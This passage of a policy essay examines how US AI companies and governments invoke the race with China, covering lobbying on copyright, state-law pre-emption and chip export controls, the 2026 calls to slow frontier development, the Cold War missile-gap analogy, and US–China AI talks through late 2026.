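A fallback is therefore worth having, but even a year without American models would cost much less than running a lab on Anthropic's scale. The calculation assumes that firms can switch at once, which they could do only if they had already tested the fallback and had enough chips to run it. A government worried about another June could start by paying for the testing and the chips.

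Secure access matters more for cyber power. A near-frontier model may miss flaws that an attacker's frontier model finds, and a country can't make up for that by using the weaker model in more offices. So Britain's and ENISA's interest in Mythos was reasonable, and a reliable agreement with Washington would probably protect them sooner than a national model could. Owning the model matters most for influence over other countries, as Britain's failed request showed, and for the profits from selling it.

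The case for owning a frontier model would become much stronger if AI began to improve itself quickly, because a fallback seven months behind would then be worth much less. If the fallback provided 50% of the benefit in the example instead of 80%, a year's cutoff would cost $15 billion, not counting any military danger. But faster progress would also make the frontier harder to reach, so most countries would probably have to pool their money and chips or rely on an ally. At the G7, Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, urged democracies to make sure they also produce "the second most capable AI", a place that China now holds.

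## How companies use the China argument

American companies drew different lessons from DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025, and each lesson suited the company that drew it. Amodei wrote soon afterwards that the release made limits on chip sales to China "even more existentially important". OpenAI cited the release in March as a reason to protect AI developers from copyright claims and state laws. Nvidia's Jensen Huang took China's progress as proof that the limits had failed.

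### What OpenAI asked for

The White House invited suggestions for its AI Action Plan in early 2025. OpenAI's reply, by its vice president for global affairs (Lehane, 2025), begins by describing the Chinese Communist Party as "determined to overtake us by 2030" and warns that the American lead "is not wide and is narrowing".

Lehane argues that Chinese developers will train on copyrighted books and articles whatever the law says, and that more data makes better models. If American companies lose the protection of fair use, which allows some copying without permission, "the race for AI is effectively over". The first part is plausible. But American developers could pay for licences, which Lehane's copyright section doesn't discuss. Licences would raise costs and might shut out small companies, but companies that paid could still train on the material.

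Lehane counted 781 state AI bills introduced that year. He proposed that companies that voluntarily let a federal office examine their models should be exempt from state rules on frontier model security. His example was California's SB 1047, a safety bill that the governor had already vetoed. In an interview quoted by Insurance Journal (2025), he said part of the incentive should be that "you don't have to go through the state stuff".

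Most state bills never become law, and Lehane didn't estimate how much the ones that pass would slow OpenAI. If complying with those laws delayed each new model by two weeks, the delay would equal about 7% of a seven-month lead. Whether that is too much depends on what the laws achieve.

Lehane also wanted tax credits, loans and government purchase guarantees for data centres, and perhaps a national security waiver from environmental review. He wanted a worldwide ban on Huawei's AI chips, and described the countries outside China's circle as a "Total Addressable Market", a sales term for everyone who might buy a product.

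OpenAI wasn't alone in asking for federal pre-emption, meaning a national law that overrides state ones. Just Security found that it was a common theme of the submissions. *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, by the law professor Abiri (2025), quotes Google asking for pre-emption and Anthropic asking the government to remove barriers to "rapid AI deployment". The China argument also predates chatbots. The paper cites the notes that Mark Zuckerberg took to a Senate hearing in 2018, which warned that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies.

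### Anthropic and Nvidia on chips

Anthropic made its fullest case to Congress on 2 December 2025, when Chhabra, its head of national security, testified to a Senate subcommittee. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most important factor America could control. He said the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as China's best, and that their makers produced perhaps 100 times as many. He asked Congress to keep H200-class chips out of China, to restrict chipmaking equipment further and to stop Chinese companies from renting chips or using frontier models abroad. Trump allowed H200 sales to China later that month. Anthropic repeated most of these requests in its 2028 paper.

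Chhabra's most vivid example only partly supports his argument. In September 2025 Anthropic caught hackers, whom it linked to the Chinese state, using Claude to attack about 30 organisations. Claude did 80–90% of the work by itself. The attack shows how useful a strong model is to spies, but the model was American, so the US lead hadn't stopped the hackers from using it. The incident supports better control over who uses American models more directly than limits on chips.

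Nvidia cites the same rivalry to argue against export controls. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters in Taipei in May 2025 that the controls were a failure, and that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years. Developers write software for the chips they have, so Huang argues that the world will keep building on American technology if Chinese developers use Nvidia's chips. If they use Huawei's, he argues, Chinese models will run best on Huawei chips and other countries will buy those too. Nvidia also had a large sum at stake, having just taken a $4.5 billion charge on chips designed for China that it could no longer sell there.

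Chhabra answered that Beijing would buy American chips only until it could replace them, and that the only "addiction" it would accept was other countries' addiction to Chinese products. Beijing's hesitation over the H200 a month later suggests he was at least partly right.

### Open models and light regulation

Meta used the China argument to defend giving models away. In a July 2024 open letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, Zuckerberg said that closing American models wouldn't keep them from China, because Chinese spies could steal them. He said it would, however, keep them from American start-ups and universities. He also pointed out that Meta, unlike its closed rivals, didn't make its money by selling access to models.

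Marc Andreessen, whose firm Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI start-ups, called Chinese dominance of AI the greatest risk of all in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). He concluded that American companies should be free to build AI as fast as they could.

| Company | Claim about China | Policy sought | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | It will train on any data and ignore American state laws | Fair use for training; federal pre-emption | Cheaper data and fewer rules |
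| Anthropic | It is short of chips and copies American models | Tighter limits on chips, equipment and model access | Weaker Chinese rivals; more chips for American buyers |
| Nvidia | It will build its own chips if it can't buy American ones | Permission to sell chips to China | Sales in a very large market |
| Meta (2024) | It can steal closed models anyway | Freedom to publish open-weight models | Wide use of Meta's technology; pressure on rivals that sell access |
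| Andreessen Horowitz | It may dominate AI if America hesitates | Light regulation | More valuable start-ups |

All five companies want America to stay ahead, but they disagree about whether to sell chips to China and whether to give models away. Their shared goal doesn't settle these questions because they also rely on different factual assumptions. Anthropic assumes that China can't replace American chips soon, while Nvidia assumes that it can. Zuckerberg thought that secrets would leak whatever companies did, while Anthropic thinks they're worth protecting. Rhodium's estimates support Anthropic's assumption about chips until at least 2030.

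### The campaign against state AI laws

In May 2025, House Republicans put a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws into Trump's tax and spending bill. Arbel and Tokson collected the arguments for it. The head of a technology trade group called the ban "important in the race against China", a lobbyist said that a "state-by-state system will only slow us down", and advertisements warned against letting China get the upper hand.

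The House passed the whole bill by a single vote on 22 May, so the result is weak evidence of support for the AI clause. The Senate voted separately on the clause on 1 July, removing it 99 to 1. Even Ted Cruz, its leading supporter, voted for removal after a compromise with fellow Republican Marsha Blackburn collapsed. Blackburn wanted states to be able to protect children and musicians. Many state attorneys general from both parties had opposed the ban, as had Amodei, who called a ten-year ban far too blunt in *The New York Times*. So two companies that both warned about China took opposite sides on pre-emption as well.

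Supporters then put money into elections. In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a political group with more than $100 million in commitments. It wanted one national AI policy and promised to oppose politicians whose rules would, in its view, help China. Meta also set up political groups. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group that backs candidates who favour AI safeguards. These sums were meant for election campaigns in general, so they don't measure how much anyone spent on pre-emption.

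Republican leaders in the House tried again that November to block states from enforcing their AI laws (Quinlan, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, 2025), but Congress left the language out of the annual defence bill. Trump then ordered federal lawyers to challenge state laws in court. On 20 March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws that impose undue burdens, according to Jones Day's *White House Unveils National AI Legislative Framework* (2026). The framework left fair use to the courts, so OpenAI didn't get the administration to ask for a copyright law either.

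On 4 June Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published the next attempt, a 269-page draft that would freeze state laws on AI development for three years and, in return, require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Labour unions and consumer advocates also objected, and House Democrats rejected the draft within hours despite Trahan's support, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

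By December 2026, 21 months after OpenAI's filing, the companies still had no federal law overriding state AI laws. Democrats had won both chambers of Congress and would take over in January. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the election but thinks a federal standard and tougher oversight are possible. Supporters used the China argument to get a ban on state laws through the House once, inside a much larger bill. They have not persuaded Congress to override state laws without federal rules to replace them, and later proposals either shortened the ban or included federal rules.

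### The call to slow down

Amodei told Congress in 2023 that pausing American AI development would hand power to "adversaries who do not share our values" (quoted in Abiri), but three years later he called for a slower pace.

Employees at frontier AI companies acted before their executives. By 28 July 2026, 1,134 of them, 267 anonymously, had signed a public statement, according to the copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026). In September an Anthropic researcher resigned, warning of the danger to humanity. Amodei then wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, and that work on preventing the risks needed time to keep up. On 12 September the heads of the four biggest labs all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

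Huamani and Chan (2026) set out the details in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*. Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators offices, badges and laptops so that they could watch its safety work, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Amodei also wanted the leading labs to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help. For agreements with China and other authoritarian states, he listed four steps, from easiest to hardest:

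1. Ban a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons.
2. Test models before release, perhaps through a global standards body.
3. Set a speed limit on AI that improves itself.
4. Limit the overall pace of development, or pause it.

China is still central to this plan, but as a country to bargain with. Altman wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". He added that pacing didn't mean stopping and that progress would still be rapid. Amodei supports a full pause only if it is verifiable and includes China, according to *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026).

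Amodei argues that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would sacrifice little strategic advantage. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* adds that Chinese labs would slow down too, because they would have less to copy. The simple copying model used earlier to explain China's steady lag gives both arguments some support. If the US slowed from 14 index points a year to 10 in that model, Chinese labs would eventually slow to 10 as well, but their lag would shrink from seven months to about four unless the US also made copying harder.

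### An antitrust suit and a leaked bill

Competitors that agree to slow down may break competition law, which is why Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver. Altman said safety work needn't wait for one. Constantin (*Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, 2026) pointed out that Europe had nobody to ask for an equivalent waiver. Aidan Gomez of Cohere objected that a few labs in one country would be writing the rules for everybody "behind an antitrust waiver".

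Subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued within a week. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes their claim that the four companies coordinated to slow AI development, which could harm people who pay for it. The plaintiffs would have to prove an agreement, and similar public statements by several executives aren't normally enough. Still, the suit gives the companies a reason to be careful about the coordination they say they need.

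Anthropic was also writing legislation. In June Amodei published an essay and a proposal for testing frontier models, and promised "substantial financial backing". On 16 October *Politico* published a confidential bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) that safety advocates found it weaker than the main bill before Congress. Evaluators wouldn't need a licence, and the government could block a model only by persuading a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Anthropic had opposed the ten-year ban on state laws, but its own draft would have overridden some of them, though it would have put federal rules in their place. The company said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

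### Whether the companies believe it

Abiri thinks the case for deregulation survives because it suits powerful people, including companies that want freedom from oversight. Arbel and Tokson call the race a "convenient alibi" for labs that neglect safety. Neither charge shows that the argument is false, since a company can profit from a claim that is true. Critics have interests too. Gomez competes with the labs that would get the waiver, publishers want to be paid for training data, and state politicians want to keep their powers.

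The best evidence that a company is insincere about China would be private documents that contradict its public statements, but none seem to have come out. Anthropic's old investor pitch about an uncatchable lead, which Amadori and colleagues quote, is consistent with its public warnings, but it is weak evidence of sincerity because investors like to hear that a lead will last.

A company's actions are more revealing when following its own argument would cost it money. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped selling to majority Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world, and an executive told the *Financial Times* that this would cost it revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Chhabra said the ban put national security ahead of near-term profit. This is decent evidence that Anthropic believes its argument, even though the ban also removed some customers who might have distilled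 Claude, and Chhabra later asked Congress to impose similar limits on Anthropic's competitors. But in a July 2025 memo that *Wired* obtained, Amodei told staff that Anthropic would seek investment from Gulf states even though this would probably enrich dictators. Although a company that fears autocracies can have reasons to take their money, Anthropic had evidently decided that refusing it on principle would cost too much.

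OpenAI's record is more mixed. In 2023 Altman asked the Senate to create an agency to license powerful models. *OpenAI points to China as reason why it should escape copyright rules* (Meyer, 2025) noted how often he had called for regulation before his company sought protection from state bills. He may have changed his mind, or preferred federal rules all along. Lehane's filing also proposed barring China from "democratic AI systems", yet five months later OpenAI published open-weight models that anyone in China could download. They weren't its best models, and the filing had favoured open models for friendly countries. But OpenAI evidently didn't think keeping its technology from China outweighed everything else.

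Meta's position changed along with its business. In July 2025, after Meta had spent heavily to catch up with the leading labs, Zuckerberg wrote that it would have to be careful about what it published. He cited safety but did not explain why the strategic case for openness he had made a year earlier no longer applied, which suggests that case may have been weaker than he claimed. Nvidia's argument is the hardest to separate from its business interest, because the policy it recommends, selling more chips, is also how it makes money.

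The September promises don't show whether the companies mean what they say, either. OpenAI said it would put off selling shares to the public in 2026 while it worked on safety. That could be a real sacrifice, or a convenient delay for a company losing over $10 billion a quarter. An agreed slowdown would also save the leading labs money while keeping smaller rivals behind them. If a lab slowed down alone and lost customers as a result, that would be much better evidence that it was sincere.

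Executives could do most of this while sincerely worrying about China, if they notice mainly the remedies that help their own companies. It therefore matters more whether each remedy would work than whether they are sincere. OpenAI could support its case against state laws by publishing how many weeks of work it has lost to them, and Nvidia could show how many Chinese developers moved to Huawei because they couldn't buy Nvidia's chips.

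## How race language has shaped government policy

American officials have cited the rivalry with China to justify both restricting chip sales and allowing them, and both scrapping rules for AI companies and imposing new ones. This makes it hard to tell what race language changed. Many of these decisions had other causes, including trade bargaining, party politics and a scandal at Nvidia.

### The first chip controls

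In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that staying a couple of generations ahead in advanced chips was no longer enough and that the United States had to "maintain as large of a lead as possible". Three weeks later the Commerce Department restricted sales of the best AI chips to China. ChatGPT came out at the end of November, so the controls weren't a response to the chatbot boom.

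Washington also had a military reason for the controls, separate from any race, because weapons designers can use the same chips as AI companies. When the department tightened the rules in October 2023, it said it wanted to keep China from buying or making chips "critical for military advantage", according to *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips* (2023). Treating AI as a race probably made the controls broader. A government worried only about weapons could have tried to block sales only to military buyers, though it would have struggled to tell them from civilian ones. Sullivan wanted a relative lead over the whole country, an aim that no particular lead is large enough to satisfy.

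People who believe in the race can still regulate AI companies. In October 2023 Biden ordered the developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. In January 2025, a week before he left office, his Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which Hogan Lovells (2025) describes as a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips that also controls the weights of closed models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would drop the rule, but did not formally do so until November 2026, according to BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Both administrations wanted America to stay ahead, but Biden's concluded that most countries should face limits on American chips, while Trump's wanted them to buy more.

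### A call for a new Manhattan Project

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan panel that advises Congress, made AI the subject of its first recommendation. Rendall and colleagues quote its proposal for a "Manhattan Project-like program" devoted to "racing to and acquiring" AGI. In its details, the proposal resembled a purchasing scheme, with multiyear government contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Pentagon's highest priority rating for their supplies.

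Congress never created the proposed Manhattan Project-style programme for AI, but American AI still had ample funding. The original Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, or a little over $30 billion in today's money. The four largest American cloud companies planned to spend about twenty times the inflation-adjusted amount in 2026 alone, mainly in the hope of profit.

In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which his order compared to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. The mission links the government's supercomputers and scientific data so that researchers can train AI on them, but it doesn't aim at AGI. The commission therefore seems to have influenced how officials talked more than what they built. Such talk can still do harm if Chinese officials believe it, and in November 2024 they could not have known that Congress would ignore the commission's recommendation.

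### The Action Plan

Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day back in office, and three days later he ordered a plan to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Under the resulting Action Plan, published in July 2025, federal agencies were to remove rules that slow AI down, speed up permits for data centres, and consider withholding AI funding from states with burdensome AI laws.

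The race frame plausibly explains the hurry over permits, because a country that thinks a close rival is catching up will want power stations and data centres quickly. It explains less of the deregulation. The Republican platform of July 2024 had already promised to revoke Biden's order, saying it hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas", in a passage that doesn't mention China. The Action Plan also told the government's standards agency to remove misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guidance on AI risk, which has no obvious connection with beating China.

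Trump would probably have cut most of these rules anyway, but framing AI as a race gave him an argument that appealed beyond his party. Abiri quotes Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate commerce committee, saying that the way to beat China was not to "saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". At a hearing Cruz held on the subject, Maria Cantwell, the committee's leading Democrat, also said "we want to win against China".

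Alongside its deregulatory measures, the plan called for CAISI to test frontier models for national security risks. It also required federally funded laboratories to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders.

### Selling chips to a rival

American policy on selling Nvidia's chips to China changed direction several times in 20 months.

| Date | Decision or event |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | Washington blocks sales of the H20 |
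| July 2025 | Washington agrees to let Nvidia sell the H20 again |
| December 2025 | Trump allows the much stronger H200, in return for 25% of the revenue |
| August 2026 | The first H200s reach Chinese companies |
| 16 November 2026 | The Commerce Department restricts the renting of American chips abroad |
| 17 November 2026 | Nvidia says it will stop selling the H200 in China |

An official can defend any of these decisions as a way to win the race. Anthropic and Nvidia, for example, both use the race to argue opposite sides on chip sales. Something else must therefore explain why policy changed when it did.

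In July 2025 the US government's reason for allowing Nvidia to resume H20 sales to China was largely trade. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the decision was part of a bargain over rare-earth magnets, which China had been withholding. In December the government's share of the revenue from chip sales was also a reason. After that, either officials were slow to release the chips or Chinese buyers were slow to take them. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", as quoted in AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Yet The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that Kessler had pressed his staff to approve the sales faster.

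Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November 2026 after reports of affairs, including one with an executive at Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore. American officials had been investigating since 2024 whether Megaspeed diverted Nvidia chips to China. Beijing has denied allegations that the Megaspeed executive was a spy. Four days after Huang resigned, the Commerce Department announced its rule on remote access. *The Wall Street Journal*, quoted in Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026), called the rule "long-awaited" but also the latest sign that the affair was influencing the administration. Both descriptions can be true if officials had wanted such a rule for years and the scandal weakened its opponents.

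The Commerce Department uses race language to state the aim of its new rule on AI chip sales abroad, which is to keep companies based in "countries of concern" from using American chips to train advanced models (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026). But the rule left H200 sales to China legal. Nvidia ended those sales itself, and its new chair, Harvey Jones, explained that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace" (Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval*, 2026).

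### Early access to frontier models

In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order inviting AI companies to give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order says it creates no licensing requirement. But that same month the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, and Conner concludes that Washington now licenses frontier models in practice.

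The order may be consistent with trying to stay ahead of China, even though 30 days is about a seventh of a seven-month lead. A delay before release costs a company sales, but it may reduce the country's lead very little, because developers can keep working on the next model while officials examine the finished one, and Chinese labs can't distil a model that nobody outside the company can use.

The models were probably the main cause of the order, because almost any government would want to see a model as good at hacking as Mythos Preview before criminals did. Race language may have influenced the policy's form. The administration kept the framework voluntary and short for American companies, and when it used compulsion, it relied on a rule about Chinese and Russian military intelligence.

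*As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) described three open policy questions in July: how tightly to control access to American frontier models, whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models in the United States, and how to get other countries to use American AI. Fear of losing to China could lead to opposite answers to each question. For example, tight control protects a model from copying, but it also sends foreign customers to Chinese suppliers.

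### Mutually assured deregulation

Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, has made the fullest case that the race frame weakens regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* calls the policy it produces the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win at AI. Each government's loosening then gives the other a reason to loosen. Abiri doesn't dispute that AI affects national security, and asks instead whether deregulation would make a country safer. It would do so only if three assumptions were true:

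1. The speed gained from deregulation produces a lasting lead.
2. Regulation slows developers down considerably.
3. The lead adds more to national security than the missing rules take away.

Abiri disputes the first by pointing out that the gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. Such leaderboard percentages mean little, and the lag in months supports a milder conclusion, that the American lead persisted but did not become too large for China to close.

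The case against the second assumption is weaker, because much of it comes from environmental law. Abiri cites a review that found environmental rules generally had small effects on competitiveness, and credits such rules with helping to create the electric-car makers Tesla and BYD. AI rules could be cheaper or more expensive than limits on exhaust fumes.

Abiri argues that unregulated models would help hostile states spread propaganda and help small groups make biological weapons. The danger is real, but American rules can't remove all of it, because they would do nothing about a Chinese open-weight model with the same abilities.

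Abiri thinks something similar happens in Beijing, but says the evidence is more circumstantial because Chinese officials deliberate in private. The main example is China's 2023 rules for generative AI. An early draft would have required companies to get a licence before launching any service and to guarantee accurate output. The final version, published that July, dropped the general licensing requirement and the accuracy guarantee. Angela Huyue Zhang, a legal scholar whom Abiri cites, argues that China's lenient approach may give its companies a short-term advantage over American and European ones. Beijing also left a comprehensive AI law out of its 2025 legislative plan, after listing one in the two previous years.

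The requirements that survived in China's 2023 rules count against Abiri's argument. Companies that offer chatbots to the Chinese public must still register their algorithms, pass a security assessment and uphold "core socialist values". Chinese regulators had registered 346 services by the end of March 2025. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated text, pictures and video. No US federal law has comparable requirements. Chinese leaders constantly talk about competition with the United States but still regulate AI heavily, because they fear losing control of information more than a few weeks' delay.

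The new American controls also complicate Abiri's argument, because fear of a rival can justify a great deal of state power. In 2026 the government that had declared a race for global dominance told one company to withdraw its models and asked another to limit a release. It also threatened to penalize chip exporters that failed to check who their customers' customers were.

But these aren't the kinds of rules Abiri wants. The June order against Anthropic kept foreigners away from two models without making either safer for Americans. Companies and the public also could not easily predict or challenge decisions made under an unpublished framework. In China, similarly, the strictest rules protect the Party from unwelcome speech. The evidence fits a narrower version of Abiri's argument, in which the race frame weakens rules that protect the public from companies and strengthens the government's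 power over who may use AI. Trump's comments also fit this version. According to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

### The missile gap

Americans have misjudged a race before. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental ballistic missile, and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on the same kind of rocket. Many Americans concluded that the Soviets would soon have far more long-range missiles than the United States. The table shows how the estimates changed.

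| Date of estimate | Source | Soviet long-range missiles |
|---|---|---|
| August 1958 | US intelligence agencies | 100 in 1960, and 500 in 1961 or 1962 |
| 1958 | Joseph Alsop, newspaper columnist | 500 in 1960 and 1,000 in 1961 |
| February 1960 | US intelligence agencies | 140–200 by mid-1961 |
| June 1961 | US intelligence agencies | 50–100 launchers |
| September 1961 | US intelligence agencies | 10–25 launchers |

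Historians now think the Soviet Union had about four working launch pads in 1961. Alsop's figure was some 250 times too high.

The early estimates were so wrong because analysts based them on what Soviet factories could build, with very little evidence of what they were actually building. The first Soviet missile was huge, slow to fuel and hard to hide, and Soviet leaders decided to build only a handful and wait for a better one. Khrushchev concealed this by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages.

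Several Americans had reasons to believe him. The Air Force, which wanted more missiles of its own, gave higher estimates of the Soviet arsenal than the Army and Navy did. Senator Stuart Symington, a former Air Force secretary with presidential ambitions, got figures from his former aide Thomas Lanphier, by then an executive at Convair, which built America's Atlas missile. John F. Kennedy took up the missile gap in the Senate in 1958 and campaigned on it in 1960. President Eisenhower doubted that the gap existed, partly because U-2 spy planes had found no deployed missiles. But the planes had photographed only part of the Soviet Union, and he couldn't discuss secret flights in public.

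Satellite photographs settled the matter. The first film from a Corona satellite, in August 1960, covered more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights combined. By September 1961, later missions had photographed most of the places where the missiles might have been.

By then the United States had several dozen long-range missiles and had stationed 60 shorter-range ones in Britain. In March 1961, weeks after his defence secretary had told reporters that there was no gap, Kennedy asked Congress for ten more missile submarines and the capacity to build Minuteman missiles twice as fast. A false belief in a Soviet lead had helped to start the programme, but the build-up continued after the September estimate corrected that belief, and ended with 1,000 Minutemen and 41 submarines. Many historians think Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba in 1962 partly because the Soviet Union was behind.

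The strongest parallel is with judgements about what China wants. Analysts who infer from its talent, factories and ambition that it must be racing to superintelligence are making the same inference as the analysts of 1958, who judged what a country had decided to do by what it could do. Satellite images can't reveal such a decision. They might show a giant data centre, but companies build those to serve customers too.

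The comparison with the Cold War missile gap fits AI models badly. Anyone can download and test the best Chinese models, and the results show they are months behind American ones, whereas the Soviet missile force hardly existed. The rivalry in AI is real, even if its purpose is in doubt. Surplus data centres can also do other work, such as running a hospital's software, which surplus missiles can't. And Chinese labs learn from each new American model, while American missiles didn't help Soviet engineers build theirs, so a needless American sprint in AI would also speed up China.

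### How Beijing answers

Chinese officials criticise American race language when speaking abroad, though they use similar language at home. At the UN Security Council in July 2023, China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, accused "a certain developed country" of seeking "technological hegemony" and building "exclusive small clubs". In November 2026 the foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning rejected political divisions in AI and called for cooperation on governing it, according to EconoTimes' *China Rejects Political Divisions in AI, Says U.S. Summit Talks Continue* (2026).

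Xi told the Politburo in October 2018 that China must occupy "the high ground" in core AI technologies. In April 2025 he called AI a strategic technology and urged officials to master advanced chips and basic software. The 2018 speech came four years before the American controls on AI chips, so they can't have caused its language. But it came six months after Washington briefly cut off the Chinese telecoms company ZTE from American parts, which showed Beijing how much China depended on them.

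Analysts quoted in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) expected Beijing to allow limited purchases of the H200 to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" while it continued to pursue self-sufficiency. When the chips arrived in August, Beijing was approving imports case by case. American licences were thought to allow each buyer up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside mainland China, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). Chinese companies could train on them abroad, and Huawei would keep most of its customers at home. The American rule of November targeted this kind of arrangement.

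### Talks at the end of 2026

The two governments first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Trump and Xi agreed to new talks at their Beijing summit in May 2026 (Chow, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, 2026). In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to warn each other of serious AI incidents, but kept chip controls out of the discussion (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). China's commerce ministry described this round as the first AI dialogue held within the two countries' trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026), so the officials who discuss AI safety are largely the ones who negotiate tariffs.

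Days later, when Xi visited Washington, both governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents, but they couldn't agree on what to call the subject. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House text used "Super Intelligence (SI)", Trump's preferred name for all artificial intelligence, while the Chinese State Council's text used "AI". So when Trump says he has discussed superintelligence with Xi, he may mean only that they discussed AI.

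In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said that the United States and China would also compare methods for testing advanced models before release, but he did not commit to slowing down. A week later it was still unclear who would staff the incident channel, what would count as an incident and what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Washington and Moscow set up their nuclear hotline only after the Cuban missile crisis, so having even a vague channel before the first AI crisis is an improvement.

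Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), though it is unclear what these are. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) describes much vaguer requests from Xi for closer coordination on AI's security risks and for AI to stay under human control. At the Asia-Pacific summit where they met, Trump also said that the United States opposed global rules that might hold AI back, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

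The disputes over chips remained unresolved, and the Commerce Department formally published its remote-access rule on the day of the meeting. The plans announced so far cover warnings and testing methods but not inspections, which each government would need before it could rely on the other to hold back.
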